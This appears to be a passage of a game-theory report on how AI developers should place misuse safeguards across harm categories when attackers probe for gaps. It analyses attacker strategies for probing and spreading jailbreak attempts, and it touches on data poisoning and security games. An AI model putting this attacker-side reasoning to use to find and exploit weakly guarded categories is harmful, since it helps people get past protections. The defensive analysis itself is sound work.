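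Because the total number of safeguards is fixed, the attacker can't assume one more missed safeguard without also assuming one more false alarm. Suppose he considers moving one safeguard from a category reported as protected to one reported as unprotected. The probe would then have missed the safeguard in its new place, which multiplies the likelihood by (1 − a)/a, and raised a false alarm in its old place, which multiplies it by (1 − b)/b. These two factors always appear together, so only their product matters. In the independent version, he can add a safeguard without removing another, so a and b matter separately.

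With a = 0.9 and b = 0.64, for example, probes rarely miss a safeguard but often raise false alarms, and Q is again 16. After three "unprotected" reports, the attacker reaches the same 0.90 and 0.14 as before.

Sonin writes that the value function also depends on a and b only through Q. This is true of expected damage once the number of "unprotected" reports is known, but not of the average over all possible numbers, because the probability of each number depends on a and b separately. With one attempt and p = 0.5, average damage is 0.440 for a = b = 0.8, 0.455 for a = 0.9 and b = 0.64, and 0.408 for a = 0.64 and b = 0.9. An attacker with one attempt needs to find only one unprotected category he can rely on, so false alarms hurt him less than missed safeguards. A developer would therefore have to measure both error rates to know how much probing helps attackers.

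### Filling and switching

The attacker now has to divide his m attempts. If he makes u attempts on an unprotected category and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵘ.

With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three and 0.94 for four. Each attempt adds half as much as the one before, because the harm may already have happened and a second success in the same category adds nothing. These figures assume that attempts are independent. There is some evidence from actual attacks about whether this holds for repeated jailbreak attempts.

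These diminishing returns eventually make it worthwhile to try a category that appears protected. Let r(x) be the chance that an apparently unprotected category is unprotected, divided by the chance that an apparently protected one is unprotected. In the example with three "unprotected" reports, r(3) is 0.904/0.144, or about 6.3. After i attempts on an apparently unprotected category, one more adds 0.904 × p(1 − p)ⁱ to expected damage. A first attempt on an apparently protected category adds 0.144 × p. The attacker should switch when the first quantity is smaller, which happens when r(x)(1 − p)ⁱ < 1. Sonin's threshold d is the smallest i ≥ 1 that meets this condition.

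In the example, 6.3 × 0.5 is 3.1, 6.3 × 0.25 is 1.6 and 6.3 × 0.125 is 0.8, so d = 3. The attacker makes three attempts on each of the three apparently unprotected categories, so his tenth attempt is the first on either of the two apparently protected ones.

| Attempts | Where they go | Expected damage added by each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | First attempt on each apparently unprotected category | 0.452 |
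| 4 to 6 | Second attempt on each of these | 0.226 |
| 7 to 9 | Third attempt on each of these | 0.113 |
| 10 and 11 | First attempt on each apparently protected category | 0.072 |
| 12 to 14 | Fourth attempt on each apparently unprotected category | 0.057 |
| 15 and 16 | Second attempt on each apparently protected category | 0.036 |

From the tenth attempt on, the attacker alternates between the two groups and adds one layer at a time. Sonin calls this "fill and switch". He proves that it is optimal by showing that any other allocation leaves at least one bomb that would do more expected damage in a different box.

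For other numbers of categories and safeguards, Sonin gives an explicit formula for the ratio:

r(x) = [(n − x)/x] × S(x − 1)/S(x), where S(y) = Σᵢ C(k, i) C(n − k − 1, y − i) Q⁻ⁱ.

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k, or zero when the choice is impossible. In the example, S(2) = 1 + 4/16 + 1/256 = 1.254 and S(3) = 2/16 + 2/256 = 0.133, so r(3) = (2/3) × 1.254/0.133, which is again about 6.3.

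The ratio also rises with x, from 1.9 for one "unprotected" report to 8.5 for four, so d goes from 1 to 4. The attacker trusts an "unprotected" report less when there are more of them, but his estimate for the apparently protected categories falls even faster. Sonin's colleague Ernst Presman proved that the ratio always rises when there are at least two more categories than safeguards, though Sonin still finds the property "a bit mysterious".

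With independent safeguards, the ratio is 0.857/0.273, or 3.1, for any mixture of reports, and d is 2. The attacker then first tries an apparently protected category on the seventh attempt instead of the tenth. If this attacker knows the exact number of safeguards, it therefore spends three more attempts on the same three categories.

The threshold is very sensitive to p. If every attempt is certain to succeed, d is always 1, because a second attempt on the same category is pointless. If p is 0.1, d rises to 18 in the example, and the attacker makes 54 attempts on the three apparently unprotected categories before he tries the others. A low p makes each attempt less productive, but it makes a good probe more valuable because the probe guides a long series of attempts.

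With a single attempt, the rule is simpler. The ratio is above 1 exactly when a + b is above 1, and when it is, the attacker chooses any category that appears unprotected. If a + b is below 1, the probes are wrong so often that he does better to choose a category that appears protected. *Symmetric Attack-Defense Game with Incomplete Information* (2026) studies a variant in which the attacker wins by attacking an unlocked object, and reduces fill and switch to this comparison. In that variant, the defender does best when a + b is exactly 1, because the reports then carry no information.

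Fill and switch also depends on the attacker assigning every attempt in advance. Suppose instead that he makes nine attempts, sees them all fail, and has one left. The failures are evidence that some of the reports were wrong. They lower his estimate for the apparently unprotected categories from 0.90 to 0.68 and raise his estimate for the other two from 0.14 to 0.47. Another attempt now has a 34% chance of success on the first group and 24% on the second, so he should use his last attempt on the first group. Sonin's rule assigns the tenth attempt to the second group because the first nine would probably have included a success, which leaves less to gain from the first group. People who try to jailbreak a model usually see at once whether it worked, so real attackers are likely to depart from the rule.

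### How much the probes are worth

Averaging over all possible reports gives the value of the game. We can measure how much the probes add by comparing this value with its value in two extreme cases, one where the attacker learns nothing (a = b = 0.5) and one where he sees exactly where the safeguards are (a = b = 1).

| Attempts (m) | Expected damage with worthless probes | With 80% accurate probes | With perfect probes |
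|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.69 |

With one attempt, 80% accurate probes raise the damage by almost half, which is 70% of the increase the attacker would get from knowing exactly which categories are protected. With ten attempts, they raise it by only about 5%. An attacker with many attempts can try every category, and the safeguards stop him only in the two protected ones. However many attempts he makes, the damage can't exceed 3, the total harm value of the unprotected categories.

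Probing therefore matters most when the attacker can make few serious attempts compared with the number of categories. That could be true of a criminal group that needs weeks to turn a model's answers into a working attack. It is less likely to be true of automated jailbreaks, which can take almost no effort per try. If an attempt takes no more effort than a probe, there is little difference between them, and the attacker may as well attack every category.

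### Attackers who need only one success

Sonin and Wright derive a fill-and-switch rule with the same threshold as Isaac Sonin's. Their model uses a single accuracy for all reports (a = b), but they note in the online appendix that the results also hold when a and b differ, provided that a + b is above 1. However, their rebels need only one success, so the rebels should spread their attacks differently from the bomber in the testing game.

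An attacker who wants total damage has a reason to move on from a target he has attacked several times, because it may already be destroyed. An attacker who needs only one success doesn't have this reason, because if the target is destroyed, he has already won. His only reason to spread his attempts is that the target he favours may be protected.

The proof in the appendix overlooks this difference by replacing the chance of at least one success with a sum over the targets and assuming that the same plan is best for both. This works well when every attack is unlikely to succeed, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the five-category example, suppose only one category is reported as unprotected and the attacker has three attempts. Fill and switch puts one attempt there and one on each of two apparently protected categories, and all three fail 27.5% of the time. Putting all three on the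 apparently unprotected category fails only 16% of the time, so an attacker who needs one success should concentrate his attempts more than the published rule prescribes.

The worked example also shows why better intelligence leads rebels to concentrate their attacks, which is Sonin and Wright's main theoretical result. With three "unprotected" reports, d is 1 when the probes are 60% accurate, 3 when they are 80% accurate and 5 when they are 90% accurate. An attacker with nine attempts spreads them over all five categories at 60% accuracy, and over three at 80% or 90%.

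Sonin and Wright's result does not always hold. For a given number of "unprotected" reports, the threshold never falls as accuracy improves. But they state the result for the expected number of different targets, and accuracy also affects how many "unprotected" reports the attacker is likely to get. Under their rule, an attacker with three attempts and 80% accurate probes hits 2.72 different categories on average. With perfect probes, the attacker finds exactly three unprotected categories and attacks each once, so attacks spread out slightly as accuracy improves. The prediction is more likely to hold when the attacker has many more attempts than there are unprotected categories.

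### The evidence from Afghanistan

Sonin and Wright could not observe how accurate the Taliban's intelligence was, so they tested the prediction indirectly, using the Taliban's opium income. Taliban fighters typically took a tenth of the opium harvest as tax between April and June, and district commanders kept most of it to pay for weapons, fighters and informants in the next fighting season. If the model is right, a district with a good harvest should see more attacks and more concentrated ones, especially where the rebels already had people watching bases and patrols.

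Fighting can affect how much opium farmers grow, so comparing attacks with actual opium revenue would have been misleading. Sonin and Wright instead predicted each district's output from its soil and its daily temperature and rainfall. They then adjusted this prediction for the previous year's national output, because a large harvest lowers the next year's price. The resulting measure, which they call opium suitability, varies for reasons that have little to do with the war.

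Their data have one entry per district per year from 2006 to 2014, 3,582 in all. The main regressions compare each district with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. They also control for trends in each opium price region, irrigation, development aid and road access. To see whether scouting mattered, Sonin and Wright checked whether suitability had a larger effect in the 70 districts where the military had recorded rebel surveillance in 2006.

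The table gives the effects of an increase of one standard deviation in opium suitability, measured in standard deviations of each outcome.

| Outcome | Average effect | Additional effect in districts with early surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| All combat | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Complex attacks on several targets | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clustering of attacks in space | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Clustering of attacks by time of day | No clear effect | 0.2 |

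Rebel attacks also caused more casualties. The effect was about three times as large for coalition troops, who were harder targets, as for government forces in general (0.28 versus 0.09 standard deviations). Mortar and rocket attacks from a distance did not increase, which Sonin and Wright expected because such attacks need fewer fighters and less money than close combat.

The direction of these results fits the model, but several are statistically weak. The additional effect on all combat is significant only at the 10% level. The additional effects on both kinds of clustering are also significant only at that level when the comparison is within the same district over time. The clustering results also use a smaller sample of 1,467 district-years, because Sonin and Wright could calculate clustering only where at least five attacks occurred in a season.

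The spatial measure can also rise simply because there are more attacks. Sonin and Wright divided the country into squares of five by five kilometres and used an index of dispersion, which is the variance in the number of attacks per square divided by the mean. If attacks double in every square, the variance quadruples and the mean doubles, so the index doubles although the pattern on the map is the same. Good harvests brought more attacks, so part of the measured clustering may just reflect the number of attacks. The time-of-day measure probably has a milder form of this problem, because it records how easily a statistical test can tell the pattern from chance, which is easier with more data. None of the reported regressions controls for the number of attacks.

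It is also uncertain whether surveillance caused the difference between districts. The weather made harvests vary almost at random, but nothing similar determined where the Taliban sent its spies. The appendix shows that districts better suited to opium were more likely to have surveillance. Districts with surveillance may also have differed in other ways that helped rebels turn money into attacks, such as having stronger local organisation. Sonin and Wright added controls for terrain, ethnicity, earlier Taliban control, intimidation of civilians and government raids. Most results held, but the estimated link between surveillance and attacks by infiltrators in the security forces became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

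The study can't be used to estimate a, b or p for language models, since it measures whether surveillance took place, not how often the spies were right. Its attackers also differ from people who misuse AI. A Taliban commander could serve the same campaign by attacking either a patrol or a base, but a fraudster who finds that fraud is well protected gains nothing from learning that biological weapons are not. This difference matters because the testing game assumes that people like the fraudster will move to another category, and the study gives no reason to expect that.

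## Where to put the safeguards when probing is expected

When all categories are equally harmful, the developer does best by choosing at random which ones to guard. If help with biological weapons would do far more damage than help with fraud, the developer has a reason to guard against the first more often, but doing so makes attackers more confident that the second is unguarded. How much the developer should favour the more serious harm depends on how much probes reveal.

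### When probes reveal nothing

Sonin solved the case where probes are no better than a coin toss and the attacker makes one attempt. Suppose this attempt always succeeds in an unprotected category. A lower success probability p would reduce all expected damage by the same factor, so the best placement would not change. If category i has harm value hᵢ and is unprotected with probability αᵢ, an attack on it does expected damage hᵢαᵢ. The attacker picks the category where this product is largest, so the developer should make the largest product as small as possible.

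To do this, it moves protection towards whichever category is currently the most attractive until several are equally attractive. In the best plan, every category that gets any protection has the same product, v, and any category that gets none has a harm value no higher than v. If the j most harmful categories share the k safeguards, their chances of being unprotected add up to j − k, so

v = (j − k) / (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/hⱼ).

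The correct j is the largest one for which hⱼ is still greater than v.

Sonin's first example has one safeguard and three categories with harm values of 4, 3 and 2. With j = 3, v is 2/(13/12) = 24/13, or about 1.85. This is less than the lowest harm value, 2, so all three categories get some protection.

| Harm value | Chance of having the safeguard | Expected damage from an attack | Attacker's equilibrium odds |
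|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7/13 | 4 × 6/13 = 24/13 | 3/13 |
| 3 | 5/13 | 3 × 8/13 = 24/13 | 4/13 |
| 2 | 1/13 | 2 × 12/13 = 24/13 | 6/13 |

The last column differs from Sonin's account, in which the attacker chooses among the three categories at random. Against this placement, all three choices serve the attacker equally well. But if the developer knew that the attacker chose each category a third of the time, it could reduce expected damage to 5/3, or about 1.67, by always guarding the gravest one. The attacker can prevent this only by choosing categories in inverse proportion to their harm values. He therefore most often attacks the least harmful category, because it is usually unguarded.

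In the second example, the third harm value is 1 instead of 2. Sharing the safeguard among all three categories would give v = 2/(19/12), or 1.26. An attack in the third category can't do that much damage even if the category is never guarded, so any protection there would be wasted. The developer should guard the first category with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7, which gives an expected damage of 12/7, or 1.71. The attacker ignores the third category even though he knows it is never guarded.

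The same formula applies when one category is far worse than the rest. Suppose a developer has two safeguards and five categories with harm values of 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It should guard the first category 98.2% of the time and the others 54%, 39%, 9% and 0% of the time, for an expected damage of 1.83. If it always guards the first category and places the other safeguard with the odds from Sonin's first example, expected damage rises by only about 1%, to 1.85. If it always guards the two worst categories, the attacker attacks the third and does damage of 3.

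Sonin's 2019 paper states this theorem for one attempt, and more attempts shift protection toward the graver categories. Suppose the harm values are 4, 3 and 1, and attempts always succeed against unprotected categories. If the attacker has one attempt, the developer's best strategy is to place its one safeguard on the category with harm 4 with probability 4/7 and on the category with harm 3 with probability 3/7. With two attempts, these probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4. With three, the attacker can hit every category, so the developer can only choose which harm to prevent and should always guard the gravest category.

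### When probes reveal everything

Perfect probes lead to the same rule for a different reason. Wherever the developer places k safeguards, at least one of the k + 1 gravest categories stays open, and the attacker finds it. With one certain attempt, the damage is therefore at least the harm value of category k + 1. Guarding the k gravest categories achieves this minimum, and Sonin concludes that the developer should do so. With harm values of 4, 3 and 2 and one safeguard, the damage is 3, compared with 1.85 when probes are worthless.

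As with equal harms, randomising gains nothing against perfect probes. Real probes lie between the two extremes, and Sonin solved one such case completely.

### Two categories and one safeguard

Suppose the more harmful category has harm value h, the less harmful one has harm value 1, and the attacker is certain to make one attempt. Sonin's numerical example uses a = 7/12 and b = 9/12, so probes detect a safeguard 58% of the time and correctly report an open category 75% of the time. The attacker can get four combinations of reports.

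| Report on the graver category | Report on the lesser category | Chance if the safeguard is on the lesser category | Chance if it is on the graver category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Protected | ab = 63/144 | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 15/144 |
| Protected | Unprotected | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 15/144 | ab = 63/144 |
| Unprotected | Unprotected | (1 − a)b = 45/144 | 45/144 |
| Protected | Protected | a(1 − b) = 21/144 | 21/144 |

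The attacker learns nothing from two identical reports, because they are equally likely under both placements. When the reports differ, they favour one placement by a factor of Q, the measure of probe quality from the previous section. Here Q is 63/15, or 4.2.

Let y be the probability that the developer guards the graver category. For each combination of reports, attacking the graver category adds h(1 − y) times the chance in the third column to expected damage, and attacking the lesser one adds y times the chance in the fourth. The attacker chooses whichever adds more. The graph of total expected damage against y consists of straight lines that meet at corners, where the attacker switches targets for some combination of reports. The lowest point is at one of two such corners.

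- At y = h/(1 + h), the attacker is indifferent when the reports agree and follows them when they differ. Expected damage is h(a + b)/(1 + h).
- At y = hQ/(1 + hQ), he attacks the lesser category unless the reports favour the graver one, and even then he is only indifferent. Expected damage is hQ/(1 + hQ).

The first corner is lower when h is below

h* = (a + b)/(ab) − 1,

and the second is lower when h is above it. In the example, h* is 129/63, or about 2.05.

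| Harm value h | Best y without probing | Best y with probing | Damage without probing | Damage with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 75% | 93% | 0.750 | 0.926 |

For h = 2, probing raises expected damage by a third but doesn't change the best placement of the safeguard. For h = 3, the developer should guard the graver category much more often than it would without probing. If it kept to the no-probing rate of 75%, expected damage would be 1, the same as if it always guarded the graver category and left the other unguarded.

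The change occurs because the developer can make probing useless by favouring the graver category strongly enough. When the developer guards that category 93% of the time, even the most encouraging probe results make it only as attractive to attack as the lesser one. The attacker then does no better than by skipping the probes and always attacking the lesser category, which is open 93% of the time. This remedy is a poor choice when the two harms are similarly severe, because it leaves the lesser category almost always open.

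At h*, the best probability of guarding the graver category jumps from 67% to 90%. Nobody can estimate the harm from misuse precisely enough to know which side of 2.05 the ratio is on, but using the wrong formula near the threshold adds little to the expected damage. For h = 2, a developer that wrongly used the second formula would guard the graver category 89% of the time, and the expected damage would be 0.894 instead of 0.889.

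The threshold h* falls as probes improve, and is 1.5 with the 80% accurate probes of the five-category example. When h is above h*, randomising saves a developer at most 1/(1 + hQ) compared with always guarding the more harmful category. For h = 10, this limit is 2.3% with Sonin's probes and 0.6% with 80% accurate ones. A developer that thinks one category is ten times as harmful as the other can therefore always guard the more harmful one and lose almost nothing.

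### Which losses are equal

When probes reveal nothing, the developer makes every category worth protecting equally attractive to the attacker. Game theorists call this the principle of indifference, in which a player chooses odds that leave the opponent no reason to prefer one good option over another. In 2019, Sonin extended the principle to informative probes. He stated as a theorem that expected losses must be equal in all categories worth protecting when the attacker responds optimally, and he cited the two-category game as an example. He withdrew this claim in his 2023 paper, where he described equal losses as a hypothesis that the same two-category solution shows to be false in general, though "strangely enough" true for some harm values.

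The numbers support the later paper. If an indifferent attacker chooses at random with equal odds, as that paper assumes, the expected loss is 0.444 in each category for h = 2, but 0.048 in the graver category and 0.878 in the lesser one for h = 3. Breaking ties differently can't make the losses equal for h = 3, because the loss in the graver category would be at most 0.097 even if the attacker chose it at every tie.

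Equal losses at h = 2 depend on the attacker splitting ties evenly, which he would not do in equilibrium. If he did, a developer that always guarded the graver category could reduce expected damage from 0.889 to 0.667. To prevent this, the attacker has to choose the lesser category in 65 of every 66 ties. The losses are then 0.296 in the graver category and 0.593 in the lesser one. Sonin's best placements and game values are still correct, since they depend only on how much damage the attacker can do, which is the same however he breaks ties.

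In every equilibrium, however, all the placements that the developer uses must lead to the same expected damage, or it would drop the worse ones. For h = 3, the attacker equalises the damage by attacking the graver category 71% of the time when the reports favour it, and never otherwise. Expected damage is then 0.926 wherever the developer puts the safeguard. Equalising losses across categories would be the wrong goal for a developer. If it saw most successful misuse in its less harmful categories, that alone would not show that it had placed its safeguards badly.

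### Three or more categories

Sonin reports that there is no explicit solution even for three categories with one safeguard. The developer then chooses two probabilities instead of one, and the attacker can receive eight combinations of reports, each with its own best response. The best placement is again at a corner, but there are many more corners and no known formula for finding the right one.

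A computer can still solve any small case. For each combination of reports, the damage from attacking a given category is a linear function of the placement probabilities, and the attacker chooses the category with the largest damage. Minimising the sum of these maxima is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The table shows this method applied to Sonin's harm values of 4, 3 and 2, with one safeguard and one certain attempt.

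| Probes | Harm 4 guarded | Harm 3 guarded | Harm 2 guarded | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 54% | 38% | 8% | 1.85 |
| 80% accurate | 67% | 33% | 0% | 2.77 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |

As the probes improve, the developer first stops guarding the least harmful category, then the middle one. Getting the odds of guarding each category exactly right doesn't help much. Against 80% accurate probes, the odds that work best against useless probes give an expected damage of 2.84, and always guarding the most harmful category gives 3.00. Expected damage is 1.85 when the probes are useless, and the developer can't avoid most of the increase by placing its safeguards differently.

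Computation grows exponentially because each extra category doubles the number of possible combinations of reports. With two safeguards in 16 categories, the developer has about 7.9 million pairs of placements and reports to consider. With 32 categories, there are about 2.1 trillion. Grouping combinations by the number of "unprotected" reports made the symmetrical game easy, but the developer can't do that if every category has its own harm value. Sonin calls the search for a general algorithm the main open problem and hopes for a method of successive approximations.

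Going from two types of attack to three is also difficult in some games without probing. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, study a defender who has graded effort and several kinds of resources, and who loses if any one type of attack gets through. They prove upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of success. They could prove that the limits coincide only for two types of attack, though their numerical tests suggest the same for more.

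### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

All of these plans work only if the attacker doesn't know the outcome of the draw. Sonin points out that it makes no difference whether he knows the placement probabilities, because the developer has already chosen them to be safe against his best possible response.

The large field of research on Stackelberg security games is based on this distinction. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In the security version, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random pattern of coverage, and an attacker who has studied the pattern picks a target. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on this research to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used another to assign marshals to flights.

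Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked whether a defender needs to know if attackers have watched closely enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded. The defender doesn't need to know this when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because the same odds are best either way. The same holds in a broad class of games where the two sides value targets differently, provided the attacker strikes only one target. When the attacker could strike two or more, the researchers found many randomly generated games in which the best plan against an attacker who knows the odds was not an equilibrium plan against one who doesn't. This could matter to AI developers, who may lose more from a jailbreak than the attacker gains, as Anthropic did when it had to suspend Fable 5.

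Korzhyk and colleagues also stress that committing to a distribution over placements differs from drawing one placement at random and committing to that. If the defender commits to a single placement, an attacker who watches will learn it. An airport can avoid this by drawing a new patrol schedule every day. A developer that draws once and then releases a model has committed to a single placement, which anyone can test for as long as the model is available.

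Even a small leak can ruin a plan that is optimal against an attacker who knows only each target's chance of being guarded. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. When the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 point if the target is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 1. Without leaks, the defender should guard each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-third of the time, for an expected score of 0. The example then lets the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard.

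| How the defender pairs its guards | Expected score if target 1's status leaks |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | −4/3 |
| All six possible pairs, with the same coverage of each target | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, with target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 |

The first two plans cover each target equally often, but the attacker can learn far more from the first. Under that plan, if he sees a guard at target 1, he knows that targets 3 and 4 are both open. The best plan always guards the target that the attacker can see, so he learns nothing by looking at it. A developer with two or more safeguards likewise has to choose which categories to guard together as well as how often to guard each, because a probe of one category is also evidence about the others.

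Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in calculating the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, the best plan roughly halved the loss from leaks compared with the standard method. When any target might leak, two simpler methods that spread coverage over many combinations of targets came close to the best plan and ran in seconds.

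### Can a developer randomise?

An attacker can test a released model repeatedly in more than one harm category. Suppose a developer has one safeguard and picks at random which of two equally harmful categories to guard. The attacker probes both, with 80% accuracy and independent errors, then makes one attempt that is certain to succeed if the category is unguarded. Expected damage is 0.80 with one probe per category, 0.94 with three and 0.98 with five. It would be 1 if the developer always guarded the same category and the attacker knew which, so ten probes in all remove almost all the benefit of choosing at random. Errors from similar questions are probably not independent, which would slow the attacker down, but he can vary his questions.

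Attackers may not even need to probe. Anthropic has announced that its special classifiers cover biology and computer security, so anyone can read which categories have the strongest protection. This situation best fits the perfect-probe version of the game, in which a developer should guard its gravest categories and accept that attackers will know which ones are guarded. Anthropic's choices were consistent with that strategy, although the company based them on severity alone.

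A developer could try to keep attackers uncertain by randomly choosing which categories to safeguard before each attempt, making earlier probes useless. If it safeguards two of the five equally harmful categories each time, and p = 0.5 as before, the attacker's chance of success on each attempt is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, whichever category he chooses.

| Attempts | Fixed draw, 80% accurate probes | Fixed draw, perfect probes | New draw before every attempt |
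|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.69 | 2.55 |

With one or three attempts, redrawing reduces the damage by 26% to 40%. With ten attempts, it is worse than a fixed draw that attackers can probe with 80% accuracy. With 15, expected damage is 3.29, above the limit of 3 for any fixed draw. Constant redrawing leaves every category open some of the time, so a persistent attacker only has to keep resubmitting his request. Redrawing makes sense only if something limits the number of attempts, such as the time each one takes or the risk of losing an account.

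A more basic objection to rotating classifiers is that a developer can run a trained classifier on every request, whereas a guard can't be in two terminals at once. To rotate protection among five categories, the developer would have to build safeguards for all five and then switch three of them off. That would only avoid some false refusals and save computing power, of which the newest designs need little. The developer would already have used the scarce resources, which are the staff time and training data needed to build the classifiers.

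Randomising is more useful for resources that can work on only one thing at a time, such as red-teamers or people who review suspicious conversations. Reviewers can choose which conversations to read after they have taken place, when it is too late for an attacker to probe for gaps in that day's coverage. Random review may uncover a new jailbreak or lead to a ban, but it does not block the attempt.

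### Stackelberg security games for AI safety

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, February 2026) suggests applying Stackelberg security games to three stages in the life of a language model, with a focus on reviewers and auditors. Milind Tambe, a co-author, also worked on the airport research and both security-game papers above.

The first stage is training. Developers often pay many people to compare a model's answers, and some of these people could submit false judgements to corrupt the model. Kim and colleagues cite research in which attackers noticeably changed a model's behaviour by corrupting 1% to 5% of such data. They propose a game in which the developer commits to a random policy for checking the data, and the attacker decides which items to corrupt.

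At the second stage, an organisation testing a model before release divides its reviewers, who may be people or weaker models, among subjects such as coding, medicine and law. The subjects correspond to targets with different values, since errors in medicine may be rarer than in coding but do more harm. The opponent is either an attacker who looks for lightly tested subjects or the uncertainty about where the model will fail. The organisation uses the game to decide how many reviewers each subject gets, and the reviewers then look for faults with red-teaming and jailbreaks.

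The third stage is deployment. A company with several models that differ in cost and reliability has to decide which model handles which tasks, and an attacker may look for tasks the company has given to a weak model.

The second proposal comes closest to dividing safeguards among harm categories, but it divides the search for weaknesses rather than the safeguards themselves. None of the three proposals includes an attacker who probes each target imperfectly and then spreads several attempts across targets. In the standard game that Kim and colleagues describe, the attacker observes the defender's strategy and attacks one target.

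Kim and colleagues argue that assuming an observant attacker is cautious. They accept that no outsider sees the whole auditing policy, but argue that attackers can learn part of it, for instance by noticing which contributors the developer tends to recheck. A policy that works despite such leaks should also work under milder conditions. That is reasonable, but solving the standard game does not produce such a policy, because the attacker in that game knows only the odds. In Xu and colleagues' example, the defender's expected score fell from 0 to −4/3 when an attacker also learned whether one target had a guard. Kim and colleagues list partial observation of random audits among the open problems.

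The proposals also differ in how well a developer could hide the draw. Data auditing is the most promising, because contributors submit their work before the developer decides what to check, and the developer can choose again for every batch. In pre-release testing, the developer can keep its choice of subjects secret, but users can later discover weaknesses the reviewers missed. In deployment, anyone can send the same task many times and learn which model usually answers it, much as they can learn which harm categories have strong safeguards.

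Kim and colleagues did not solve any of these games or test them on data. To do either, researchers would first have to quantify the harm from a missed fault in each subject, with enough weight on rare disasters. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to represent them as resources in one game. Many tasks combine several subjects, so it is unclear what counts as a single target. Researchers would also need to infer attackers' aims, which are given in the game, from small collections of jailbreak attempts and red-team records.

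The success of security games at airports is limited evidence that they would work for dividing safeguards among harm categories. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that systems based on these games saved the US government over $100 million. But an airport has a short list of terminals, its police can judge how important each one is, and its patrols can follow a new schedule every morning.

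## Graded effort and the value of scouting

In the testing game, a category either has a lock or it doesn't, but real safeguards vary in strength. A developer can train a classifier on more examples, have red-teamers attack it for longer, or set it to block more borderline requests. Attackers also choose how hard to try. General Lotto games model contests like this, where each side chooses an amount of effort and the larger amount wins.

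Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, added reconnaissance to this kind of game. Their problem came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, which wanted to know how to use a drone that sometimes spots enemy troops on their way to a battlefield. The paper doesn't discuss language models. In this report, the troops stand for a developer's effort on one harm category, and the attacker has the drone.

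### Budgets that hold on average

In a Blotto game, a player with 12 units sends all 12 every time. In a General Lotto game, which Sergiu Hart introduced in 2008, the player only has to average 12, so they could send 24 half the time and nothing the other half.

A General Lotto game is easier to solve than a Blotto game because a player can choose a random plan for each battlefield separately instead of coordinating the plans across all of them. Paarporn and Marden point out that General Lotto games have exact formulas for any budgets, while Blotto games have them only in special cases.

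The rule is more realistic for many categories than for one. With a single category, it could require a developer to spend up to twice its budget, which the developer can't easily do. But if the developer independently drew an effort level anywhere between zero and twice the average for each of 16 categories, the total would be within about 14% of the budget roughly two times in three.

Let D be the developer's average effort on one category and A the attacker's. The attacker succeeds if he spends at least as much as the developer did. Without scouting, a developer with the larger budget should choose its effort at random, with every amount from 0 to 2D equally likely. Each unit the attacker spends, up to 2D, then adds 1/(2D) to his chance of success, so he wins at most A/(2D) of the time however he divides his effort. That is 25% when A is half of D.

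### What a scout adds

In the game with scouts, the attacker sees the developer's exact effort with probability u before choosing his own, and otherwise sees nothing. His scouts never give a false report, unlike the probes in the testing game.

An attacker who sees the developer's effort has two sensible choices. He can match it exactly and win, or he can spend nothing and save his effort for another occasion. His chance of winning, if both sides play as well as they can, is:

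- A/D, if A/D is at most u
- (u + A/D)/2, if A/D is between u and 1
- 1 − (1 − u)²/[2(A/D − u)], if A/D is at least 1.

| Attacker's effort | u = 0 | u = 0.25 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.75 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the developer's | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal to the developer's | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Twice the developer's | 75% | 84% | 92% | 97.5% | 100% |

In the first row, scouting stops helping once u reaches 0.5. Suppose u is 0.25 and the developer still draws its effort evenly from 0 to 2D. The attacker matches everything he sees, which wins a quarter of the contests and uses 0.25D of effort on average. He spends his remaining 0.25D on the contests he can't see, which adds 0.25D/(2D), or 12.5%, for a total of 37.5%. When u is 0.5, matching everything he sees takes all his effort, so he couldn't use the extra opportunities that better scouting would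 reveal.

Scouting can at most double a weaker attacker's chance of winning, because it at most halves the effort he needs per win. An attacker who can't see the developer's effort uses an average of 2D per win, since he sometimes uses more than he needed and sometimes uses too little and loses. An attacker who can see it only has to match it. The developer can keep the attacker's effort per win from falling below D by using exactly D every time, which limits the attacker's chance of winning to A/D.

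Brethouwer and colleagues see the same limit in Ukraine, which receives excellent intelligence from its allies but sometimes lacks the weapons to act on it. They offer this as an illustration and did not test the model on data from the war.

### When the developer should stop randomising

The developer's best plan depends on how A/D compares with u and with 1.

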